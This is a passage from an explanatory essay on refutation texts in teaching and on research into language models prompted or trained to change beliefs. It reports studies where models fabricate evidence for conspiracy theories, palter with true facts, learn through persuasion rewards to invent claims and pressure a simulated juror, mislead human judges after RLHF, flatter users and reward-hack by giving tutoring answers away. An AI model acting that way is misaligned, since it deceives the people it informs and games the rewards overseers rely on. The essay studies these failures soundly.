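- Repeating a false claim might make it more familiar, and so easier to believe. Someone who had never heard that a vaccine causes infertility might remember the claim and forget that it was false.
- People might defend a belief more strongly if it is part of their identity.

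Danielson and colleagues say the evidence now suggests that backfire effects are rare and small, and their own analysis found no sign of widespread ones. But an average can't rule out backfire effects for particular readers. The familiarity problem would be most likely among people who never had the misconception, and some experimenters deliberately exclude people whose beliefs are already accurate.

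The most important criticism concerning the difference between belief and understanding is that correcting a fact may not change how a reader understands the concept. Asterhan and Resnick note that some of the successful studies dealt with isolated beliefs, such as that ostriches bury their heads in the sand. You can give up that belief without rethinking anything else about ostriches. To understand evolution, however, you have to combine several ideas, including variation within a population and selection over many generations, and drop the intuition that animals change because they need to.

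Danielson and colleagues accept the distinction. They think correcting a misconception about the greenhouse effect may change how a reader thinks global warming works. But a reader who learns that vaccines don't cause infertility may store this as a single fact and understand no more about viruses than before.

Asterhan and Resnick tested refutation texts on 100 Israeli undergraduates who had no university training in the life or exact sciences. All of them read the same explanation of natural selection, which used the example of how giraffes got long necks. For about three quarters of them, the text also named common misconceptions and said they were wrong. The students then answered questions about other animals. They judged statements as true or false, explained their choices, and wrote a full account of how a trait had evolved.

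The researchers scored improvement on a scale where 100 meant gaining every mark a student had missed on the first test. Immediately after reading, refutation readers had gained 43 points on average, while expository readers had lost 2. A week later, the average gains were 46 and 9 points. On the question that required a full explanation, 75 percent of refutation readers made a substantial improvement, compared with 55 percent of expository readers. This is much better evidence of understanding than a true-or-false score, because the students had to apply the theory to animals the text hadn't mentioned. But it comes from one small study on one topic, and other studies of complex topics have found weaker effects or none.

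Some of the students also discussed wrong answers in pairs after reading the refutation text. A week later, they did no better than students who had read the text but worked through problems alone.

### Belief or understanding?

The two meta-analyses reach similar results but describe them differently. Schroeder and Kucera included only studies that measured the learning of facts, and excluded measures of beliefs or opinions. Danielson and colleagues call their main outcome "accurate beliefs", although the tests they included ranged from true-or-false questions to essays.

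A pupil who marks "summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun" as false might be reporting a belief or what the textbook says. These will be the same for most pupils, and on most topics the distinction makes little difference. But they can differ on evolution, as Kahan showed by wording the same question in two ways. Mason and Geller say that their true-or-false judgements measure belief, and that memory would need a separate test. Understanding would need a third.

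Asterhan and Resnick's full-explanation question comes closer to testing understanding separately from belief. Students had to explain how a trait had evolved according to the theory of natural selection, so a student who rejected the theory could still get full marks. Neither students' religiosity nor their attitudes to evolution were significantly related to how much they improved. The refutation text apparently helped both sceptics and believers explain the theory, but the test didn't show whether the text led any sceptics to believe it.

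Danielson and colleagues predicted that refutation texts would have a larger effect on open questions, such as essays, which tend to require deeper knowledge. The effect on scores after reading was 0.39 for open questions and 0.45 for closed ones, such as multiple choice, and the difference wasn't significant. Readers had evidently learned more than how to recognize a correct answer, but the open questions included free recall, and people can recall a paragraph without being able to use what it says.

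Even researchers find it hard to tell what a test measures. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues classified biology studies by whether their tests could detect restructured ideas or only added facts. All the papers they selected aimed at conceptual change, but 39 percent measured only added facts. When two of the reviewers first classified a sample of papers independently, they agreed just 68.5 percent of the time.

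### Is a refutation text teaching or persuasion?

Refutation texts support the view that good teaching is often also persuasion. The writer decides in advance which belief readers should give up, and the text fails if they keep it, so it counts as persuasion by McKenna's test of direction. It isn't indoctrination in Snook's sense as long as the writer would drop the lesson if the evidence changed.

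A writer who didn't care about the evidence could use the same structure. None of the steps in the Knowledge Revision Components framework requires the new idea to be true. Someone could state that many people think the Earth's tilt causes the seasons, call this a myth and offer a smooth but false explanation based on distance from the Sun. The experiments in these meta-analyses tested corrections of misconceptions, so they don't show how well such a text would work. But readers who couldn't check it would be at risk of believing it.

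A system optimized for understanding would also have good reason to write refutations. In Asterhan and Resnick's study, naming the misconceptions helped students explain new cases, even though both groups read the same account of natural selection. A system optimized only for belief change would have a reason to include an explanation, because Mason and Geller's students often gave up misconceptions after reading an explanation alone. Both systems might produce the six sentences about the seasons for a reader who believes the distance theory.

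As with the drug, they would stop explaining at different points. A developer who scored both with true-or-false questions about distance would miss this difference and give full marks to a text like the one about the falcon.

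## What changes when a language model is optimized or told to change beliefs

People who write refutation texts for schools usually believe the correction and want pupils to understand it. A language model can write the same kind of text for anyone, in support of any claim. Someone who wants readers to believe a claim can instruct the model to argue for it, send readers only the model's most convincing drafts, or train the model with a reward for changing minds. Researchers have tried all three methods, mostly on politics and conspiracy theories, and some also checked whether what the models wrote was true.

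### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), covers conversations between 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models about 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, people moved an average of 9.4 points toward that stance.

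These instructions gave every model a target-belief objective. The researchers then optimized two versions of Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, further for persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a conversation would change someone's mind. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model rated most persuasive. In other conditions, the researchers trained Llama to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round.

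| Method | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted belief change | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |

The reward model raised the smaller Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. The reward model only chose among Llama's own drafts, so accuracy fell because the drafts that scored well for belief change contained slightly more errors. About two more claims in every hundred were inaccurate, a difference few readers would notice.

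However, the unfiltered Llama was also told to persuade. The 2.22 points are therefore the accuracy lost by selecting harder for belief change in a system that was already arguing for one side. None of the models was told simply to explain the issue, so we can't tell from this experiment how much accuracy a developer would lose by choosing persuasion over explanation.

Imitation had a different effect, perhaps because the models copied everything about a conversation and not just what made it persuasive. Some of the conversations came from GPT-4o, which may have been more factually accurate than the models that imitated it.

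The filter had a smaller effect on commercial models, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform drafts, leaving the filter less to choose from. A routine update had a larger effect than the filter. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI rewarded between the two releases, so the model may have become more persuasive without anyone intending it.

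Most experiments on persuasion by language models measure only short-term changes in attitude, a limitation that Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) criticize in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, retested some participants a month later and found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

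### Facts persuade, even when some of them are wrong

Each model in the UK study also received one of eight prompts at random. One told it to tell stories, and another to listen carefully before arguing. The most effective prompt told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The prompts to listen first and to appeal to the person's own moral values both did worse than the plain instruction.

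The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. When the models were most persuasive, their text was full of figures and evidence, as people expect of a good explanation.

With the facts prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. A model with web search checked the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. In the combinations of model, prompt and training that persuaded best, 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

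Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. When they told the larger Llama to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making so many claims.

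False claims can help someone detect a persuader even if they don't make the persuader more effective. Training a system to produce a target belief doesn't reward it for checking facts, so errors can accumulate even when they bring no reward.

The newest models in the UK study were GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same facts prompt on later models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The prompt had no overall advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 persuaded slightly more people with it, but GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by only 11 percentage points with the facts prompt, compared with 20 with a plain instruction to persuade.

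Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Named sources and numbers were not significantly associated with how much people changed their views. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative, had the strongest association. Such calls don't belong in an explanation of how a minimum wage works, so a persuasive text doesn't always qualify as an explanation.

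People changed their beliefs less when the model acknowledged uncertainty or trade-offs. Hedging may not be the cause, because the researchers didn't assign strategies at random and a model may hedge more with people who push back. But if hedging does weaken persuasion, rewarding a model for changing beliefs will train it to leave out exceptions and drawbacks, which readers need to work out what happens in new cases.

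### The same instructions with the target reversed

The political experiments included few issues with a right answer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied conspiracy theories, where one side is usually wrong. They asked Americans to name a theory they were unsure about and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory.

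In one experiment, 814 people talked with the standard version of GPT-4o, which was told to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. The instructions were otherwise the same, and both sets allowed the model to invent evidence. Confidence in the theory rose by 11.9 points when GPT-4o argued for it and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it. The sizes of these changes were not significantly different. One participant thought the government might be using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for this with fabricated evidence, the participant's confidence rose from 49 to 99.

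In this experiment, the model arguing against a conspiracy theory was instructed to move people toward a fixed conclusion, just like the model arguing for one, even though its task resembled teaching. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories as false, so the evidence usually supported the model arguing against them. Both models were allowed to lie, but the one arguing against the theories made fewer false claims (4.5 percent, compared with 22.8 percent), presumably because it had less need to lie.

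Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They said the model arguing for the theory gave them more new information, made better arguments and was more collaborative, and they didn't rate it as any more biased. Costello and colleagues suggest that these ratings are partly because people had picked theories they found somewhat credible, so a model arguing against the theory was challenging their judgement. Nobody tested what the participants had understood, and a developer who rewarded explanations for seeming informative would have favoured the misleading ones here.

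In another experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theory still worked about as well, lowering confidence by 10.98 points, but arguing for it now raised confidence by only 4.55 points. This effect was smaller partly because, about 15 percent of the time, GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory. In a sample of these conversations, the researchers found that the model often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those participants' confidence fell by 14 points.

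In the other conversations, GPT-4o did argue for the theory, and its effect was about 64 percent as large as when it was free to lie. Only 6 percent of its claims in this experiment were false. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. A model can do it by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context, much like McKenna's historian or the persuader that reports only successful drug trials. The instructions asked GPT-4o to be both truthful and persuasive, so this result also resembles the one for the mixed objective, under which one of the failed trials was still hidden.

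Costello and colleagues then tested newer models. They allowed the models to invent evidence but left each developer's usual safeguards in place. The table shows the results when they told each model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Change in confidence in the theory (points) | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | +11.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, with instructions to be truthful | +4.6 | 6% |
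| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

The newer models Claude, Grok and Gemini all persuaded people more than GPT-4o had, and made false claims more often. Claude persuaded people the most, although Grok and Gemini made false claims about twice as often as Claude did. This fits the idea that false claims aren't what persuades people, but the models differ in many other ways too.

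GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. OpenAI had evidently trained this model in a way that made them ineffective.

### Training a model on a simulated juror

Training a model with rewards, known as reinforcement learning, takes thousands of conversations, so researchers usually replace the human audience with a second model.

Cheng and You rewarded a small Llama model for moving a simulated reader toward a target opinion on a seven-point scale. In three-round conversations, training raised the average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The trained model also did better with two kinds of simulated reader not used in training, so it had learned more than the quirks of one reader. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) read the simulated person's beliefs from inside the model after every turn,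 which gives the persuader a reward for each remark instead of one for the whole conversation.

These rewards ignore whether the persuader tells the truth. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied how that affects the arguments, using records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence for each case. A larger model played the juror and stated a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting, so it was almost exactly a target-belief objective.

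Some stubborn jurors began at a probability of 0.1. Before training, the two prosecutor models raised this by 0.49 and 0.37. After 100 steps of training, both raised it by 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also distorted real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Although they had trained only on trials, they also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice.

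One case was the 1804 trial of Francis Smith for killing Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith, where people had been afraid of a ghost. One fabricated claim was that nobody had reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing. The claim sounds like any other fact about the case, and a juror would have to search the evidence to find that nothing in it supports the claim.

Wei and colleagues found that the strategies associated with the largest shifts in the juror's belief included false information, distorted evidence and pressure, but also some honest strategies, such as logical argument. The reward didn't depend on whether the persuasion was honest, so training could favour whichever kind of strategy the model found first.

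This seems to conflict with the UK study, where made-up information didn't help. One possible reason is that the prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence. If facts persuade, a model that has used up its evidence can add more only by inventing them, while a model discussing politics can draw on everything it learned in training. A simulated juror might also accept claims that a person would doubt. The same model played the juror and checked the arguments for fabrications, so a blind spot in that model could have affected both the reward and the results.

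The models didn't always identify their own fabrications as false. Wei and colleagues asked them whether claims that the prosecutors had invented were true. As training went on, the models accepted more of these claims as true, and they made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial. So some of the false claims came from confusion rather than deceit. The reward increased fabrication whether or not the model could identify the claims as false, which is another reason to focus on what training selects for, not what the model intends.

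It also helps explain why training the models to detect fabrications didn't reliably make them more honest. The most effective approach combined guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest examples to imitate, and a penalty in the reward for dishonest strategies. The penalty changed the objective, because changing beliefs was no longer enough to earn the full reward.

### When explanations favour the truth

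In everyday life, a detailed explanation is often a sign that someone knows the subject. Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) tested this in *Explanations*, with people instead of models. Speakers answered 15 questions about finance, such as whether actively managed funds beat passive ones after fees, and recorded their reasons. A speaker could earn a bonus if a listener then answered correctly, and the listeners knew about the bonus. The speakers therefore had something close to an accuracy objective, although many were wrong.

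Listeners first gave their own answer. They then received either the speaker's answer alone or the answer with the speaker's explanation. The table shows how many listeners switched to the speaker's answer when it differed from their own.

| Who was right at first | Switched after seeing the answer only | Switched after also hearing the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | 42.8% | 55.8% |
| The listener | 23.1% | 22.9% |

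Explanations helped correct answers spread but made no difference to the spread of wrong ones, mainly because people with wrong answers gave worse explanations. Listeners heard a sound argument in 56 percent of the cases where they could learn something from the speaker, but in only 5 percent of the cases where the speaker could mislead them. Explanations of correct answers were also more detailed, better organized and more nuanced. Graeber and colleagues estimate that this richness accounts for about 60 percent of the difference between the two rows.

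They warn that the pattern might weaken or even reverse when speakers have a reason to persuade, and note that conspiracy theories often come with very rich explanations. Costello and colleagues' results fit this warning. A person who is wrong about investment funds often has little to say, but a language model can produce as much detail for a false claim as for a true one. Richness is therefore much weaker evidence of truth when the explanation comes from a model, especially one optimized for belief change.

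Explanations that aren't meant to help readers judge accurately can make false answers more convincing. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 589 people true and false news headlines. An AI system then called each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and for about half the participants it also gave a reason. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the reasons by completing the sentence "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...". The same model could therefore produce an honest or a deceptive explanation depending on one word of the prompt.

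When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, people's belief in it rose by 0.71 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. When the AI wrongly called a true headline false, belief fell by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. But if people's first ratings were already fairly accurate, honest explanations had less room to change them, which could account for part of the difference.

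The honest and deceptive explanations didn't differ significantly in length, emotional tone, reading level or subjectivity. But people were less likely to believe a false headline when the explanation, even if true, wouldn't support the conclusion. Readers can check whether an explanation supports its conclusion without knowing anything about the subject. This only catches careless deception, though, because a false premise can logically support a false conclusion.

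Adding persuasion to a model's sincere answer doesn't seem to help readers either. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had GPT-4o predict whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. It explained its predictions in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The 320 participants made their own predictions after seeing GPT-4o's, and were no more accurate with any of the explanations than with the prediction alone. The explanations made them follow GPT-4o more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

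### What the text gives away

Readers can learn little from a text's style about whether it was written to change their beliefs. Some persuasive habits, such as calls to action, are easy to notice, but a model can easily avoid them. People who distrust chatbots are not necessarily better at spotting a persuasive one. Wardle and colleagues read transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, and found that some participants dismissed it as naive or gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". That kind of suspicion is about machines in general, so it would apply equally to a chatbot that was trying to explain.

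Accuracy is more informative, provided that someone checks the claims. When GPT-4o was free to lie, it made false claims about five times as often when arguing for conspiracy theories as when arguing against them, so a fact-checker could have told the two apart. After it was instructed to be truthful, the gap shrank to 6 percent versus 4 percent, and a fact-checker would need to check a great many claims to detect it. Errors alone don't prove that a system has a target-belief objective, because a system that explains as well as it can will still make mistakes. Mistakes that nearly all favour the same conclusion are more suspicious.

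When every statement is true, omissions should reveal more than errors, but they are harder to count, and none of these researchers measured them directly. Costello and colleagues came closest by giving everyone whose model had argued for a theory a follow-up conversation, in which a second model corrected the false claims. In the experiment with the standard GPT-4o, confidence in the theory then fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below its original level. In the experiment with newer models, people whose model had argued against the theory also had a corrective conversation, and their change of mind persisted.

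This is much like giving readers the facts a persuader left out and seeing whether their confidence falls. But the models on both sides were told to persuade. The correction exposed those arguing for a badly supported belief, while those with the evidence on their side passed, just as a persuader passes when all four drug trials succeed.

A single conversation isn't enough to distinguish those models from a system that follows the evidence. A tester has to reverse the target belief and check whether the model then argues the opposite side. GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok usually did. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theory, whichever side it was instructed to take.

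## Rewarding understanding, and the measures that stand in for it

Developers can easily score a model on how much it changes beliefs by asking people how confident they are before and after a conversation. No single question measures understanding. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils understand the seasons has to set them problems they haven't seen, such as whether a planet with an upright axis would have seasons, and mark the answers. Few developers could afford to test people this way after every conversation in a training run.

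Developers therefore reward a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies understanding. But training favours anything that raises the score, including shortcuts that don't improve understanding. AI researchers call the use of such shortcuts reward hacking. Each proxy encourages a different shortcut, as a lesson on the seasons shows.

| What earns the reward | How a model could earn it without helping anyone understand |
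|---|---|
| The reader likes the explanation | Agree with the reader's theory that distance causes the seasons |
| The reader reports having understood | Tell a smooth story that skips the difficult part |
| The pupil answers the homework question correctly | Give the pupil the answer |
| The reader's confidence matches the evidence | Say "it's almost certainly the tilt" and stop |
| The pupil does well on a later test | Drill the questions that are likely to come up |

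### Approval

Approval is the most common of these rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from people's choices between a model's answers. If people can't tell whether an answer is right, this training rewards answers that look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this had happened in an ordinary training setup. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. After training, the share of the models' work that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but its accuracy hardly improved. People also accepted many more of the wrong answers.

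| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted judgements of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

The untrained story model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, which made the errors easy to catch. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics.

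Later work casts serious doubt on these numbers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never received the stories, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The model in training received only the opening of each story, which in about 87 percent of cases wasn't enough to work out the answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98 percent of the time.

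They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model that could read them, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward increased. They corrected only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part with human judges, so they haven't shown that approval training is harmless. But the original figures probably exaggerate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

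Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' feedback rather than paid annotators' judgements. The faulty experiment also resembles a common situation. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug, like a reward model that hasn't seen the story, can't check the answer against the facts.

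A related worry is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how this can happen. If people slightly prefer answers that accept what they already think, the reward model learns to reward agreement, and training against it magnifies the preference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked for that initial preference in three large datasets of human preferences. The answers people preferred were only modestly more agreeable than the ones they rejected, and often the agreement was appropriate because the user had said something true. In one of the datasets, people often marked answers down for validating the user. Approval therefore doesn't always reward flattery, and whether it does depends on who is judging and what they are judging.

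### The feeling of having understood

A developer could ask readers whether an explanation helped them understand, instead of whether they liked it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared people's responses to this question with how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

They gave high-school graduates eight hard problems each, taken from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Most participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, and half of them were wrong. Participants had to say whether each answer was correct, and earned 25 cents whenever they judged correctly. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

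- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning
- the answer with a summary of that reasoning, similar to what the best-known chatbots show
- the answer with an argument that it was right, which a different model wrote afterwards
- the answer with arguments for and against it, also written afterwards by the other model

In the table, the false-trust rate is the share of the answers people accepted that were in fact wrong.

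| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct | False-trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

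The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Arguments for and against did best overall, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did with no explanation.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increase false trust, but their own false-trust rates were highest for people who saw no explanation. This rate can fall just because people accept more right answers, even if they catch no more of the wrong ones. The share of wrong answers accepted is a better guide, and by that measure only the one-sided argument did worse than no explanation. The differences are also small for a study of this size. People in each condition judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54 and 47 percent is about seven judgements, which could easily be chance.

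There is still good reason to expect two-sided explanations to help. A fluent argument from a language model is weak evidence that an answer is right. Readers who also see an argument against the answer can compare the two, and the opposing argument can point to the actual mistake if the answer is wrong but has to rely on weaker objections if it is right.

Readers need some knowledge to compare the two arguments. When people thought they might be able to solve a problem given more time, they judged 64 percent of answers correctly with both arguments and 47 percent with the answer alone. When they said they couldn't solve it at all, they judged 57 percent correctly with both arguments and 59 percent with R1's full reasoning.

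Felt understanding gave a different ranking. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83 percent of the time for the one-sided argument, 72 percent for the two-sided one, 64 percent for the summary and 57 percent for the full reasoning. But another model wrote the one-sided argument after R1 had answered, so R1 hadn't used it to reach its answer. A developer who chose explanations by felt understanding would have picked the kind that led people to accept the most wrong answers.

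Feeling helped was also misleading with R1's own reasoning. When people found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. With the explanations that the other model wrote afterwards, people did judge better when they felt helped. With two-sided explanations, they were right 64 percent of the time when they felt helped and 51 percent when they didn't. With one-sided explanations, the figures were 60 and 50 percent.

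### Explanations in the form of stories

Many companies use statistical models to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. A common way to explain such a decision is to list how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the score. Another is to say what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Data scientists can use these explanations to find errors, but most applicants struggle with them. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) proposes using a language model to turn them into short stories, and cites research suggesting that non-experts take in stories faster than logical or scientific descriptions.

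Marusich and colleagues report that, in tests by the researchers who proposed these stories, general users found them more convincing than the original output in 93 percent of cases for the lists and 90 percent for the statements about what would have to change. Stories based on the lists also tended to greatly improve users' scores on objective questions about the model's reasoning. These results suggest that a story's appeal isn't enough to show that it misleads people.

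But understanding how a model reasoned is different from knowing when it is wrong. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only GPT-4o's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations made this difference smaller, which may be why they didn't make people's decisions more accurate. Thirty percent of the people who saw predictions alone did better than GPT-4o, compared with about 23 percent of those who also read a persuasive explanation, although this gap wasn't statistically significant.

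*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) reviews similar findings. In one experiment, a language model's summaries made lists of this kind sound more plausible without making them more transparent. In another, a chat assistant's natural explanations led people to trust a system even when its predictions were wrong. As a remedy, the paper proposes having language models play devil's advocate against AI explanations, which is close to the two-sided format that did best in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

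### Solving the problem after the lesson

A developer can test what people can do instead of asking them how they feel. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a language model tutor this way, using a second language model as the student. The two discussed a mathematics problem that the student model usually got wrong on its own. The student then tried the problem several times, and the tutor received a higher reward the more often the student succeeded.

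The obvious shortcut is to tell the student the answer. To discourage this, other models read the whole conversation and judged whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether it had guided the student helpfully. The reward was

reward = s − λ(1 − g)

Here s is the share of the student's attempts that were correct, and g is 1 if all the judges accepted the conversation and 0 if any rejected it. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the student gets 100 percent of attempts right when the tutor gives away the answer and 60 percent right when it gives good hints. With no penalty, the tutor's reward is 1 for giving the answer away and 0.6 for the hints. With λ at 0.75, the penalty lowers the reward for giving the answer away to 0.25, which is less than the reward for the hints. In this example the penalty works only if λ is above 0.4.

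The results followed the same logic.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solving rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave away the answer in nine out of ten conversations. It was the worst teacher, yet it produced the largest gain in the table. Some tutors with a low penalty took the same shortcut more subtly, for example by asking the student to work out "2+3" as the last step. A tutor can also be too strict. A version of LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, gave away under 1 percent of the answers but raised the student's solving rate by only 4.3 points.

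The main weakness of this reward is that the student is tested on the same problem it has just discussed, while it can still see the conversation. Even a genuine gain therefore doesn't show that it could solve a different problem the next day. The student model can't learn anything lasting, because training changes only the tutor. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a real measure of learning would be a delayed test of whether students can apply what they learned to new problems. They used one student model, one subject and no human students.

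*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more realistic simulated student. The simulator tracks which ideas the student has mastered as the lesson goes on. It also gives each student a profile of traits such as attention and perseverance, so some students go off task or hold on to a misconception. When human experts tried to tell the simulator's replies from those of real pupils, they were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

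PEARL's reward is also broader, with a judge model scoring each complete lesson on eight qualities: accuracy, not giving away the answer, completeness, managing how much the student has to take in at once, guiding with questions, getting students to reflect on their own thinking, adapting to the student, and emotional support. When an outside model rated the lessons on the same qualities, the average score rose from 69 to 84 out of 100, and the score for not giving away answers rose from 41 to 77. Experienced teachers who compared lessons without knowing which tutor gave them preferred PEARL to the model it started from about two-thirds of the time, counting ties as half, but they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to PEARL.

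A model can also find shortcuts to this reward. In an early version, lessons grew from about 7 rounds to 17 as the scores rose, so Chang and colleagues had to add a length penalty. More fundamentally, none of the eight scores measures what the student can do after the lesson. The judge model rewards lessons that look like good teaching, so this is an approval reward with a well-informed judge. PEARL's judge agreed with teachers about which of two lessons was better 82 percent of the time, so it captures much of what teachers value. But teachers can also be wrong about which lessons work, and testing lessons on a simulated student can't show when they are. Chang and colleagues say that their simulator can't capture the full complexity of real students and doesn't model long-term learning.

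### Getting the reader's confidence right

The accuracy objective is easier to turn into a training reward, because a developer needs only questions with known answers and readers who will state their confidence. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model this way in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. The model writes a paragraph on a topic without seeing the question. A reader then uses the paragraph to give a probability for each possible answer, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

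This reward is a strictly proper scoring rule, like squared error, so the model does best when readers end up exactly as confident as they should be. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's preferred one is right 60 percent of the time. If the model convinces the reader to be 99 percent sure of it, the average reward is 0.6 × ln 0.99 + 0.4 × ln 0.01, or about −1.85. If it leaves the reader at 60 percent, the average rises to about −0.67.

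Band and colleagues trained Llama in two steps. First, they had it write many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model combined these into one, giving each claim a confidence based on how many of the paragraphs contained it, and Llama learned to imitate the result. They then improved Llama further with reinforcement learning, using an artificial reader in place of a person.

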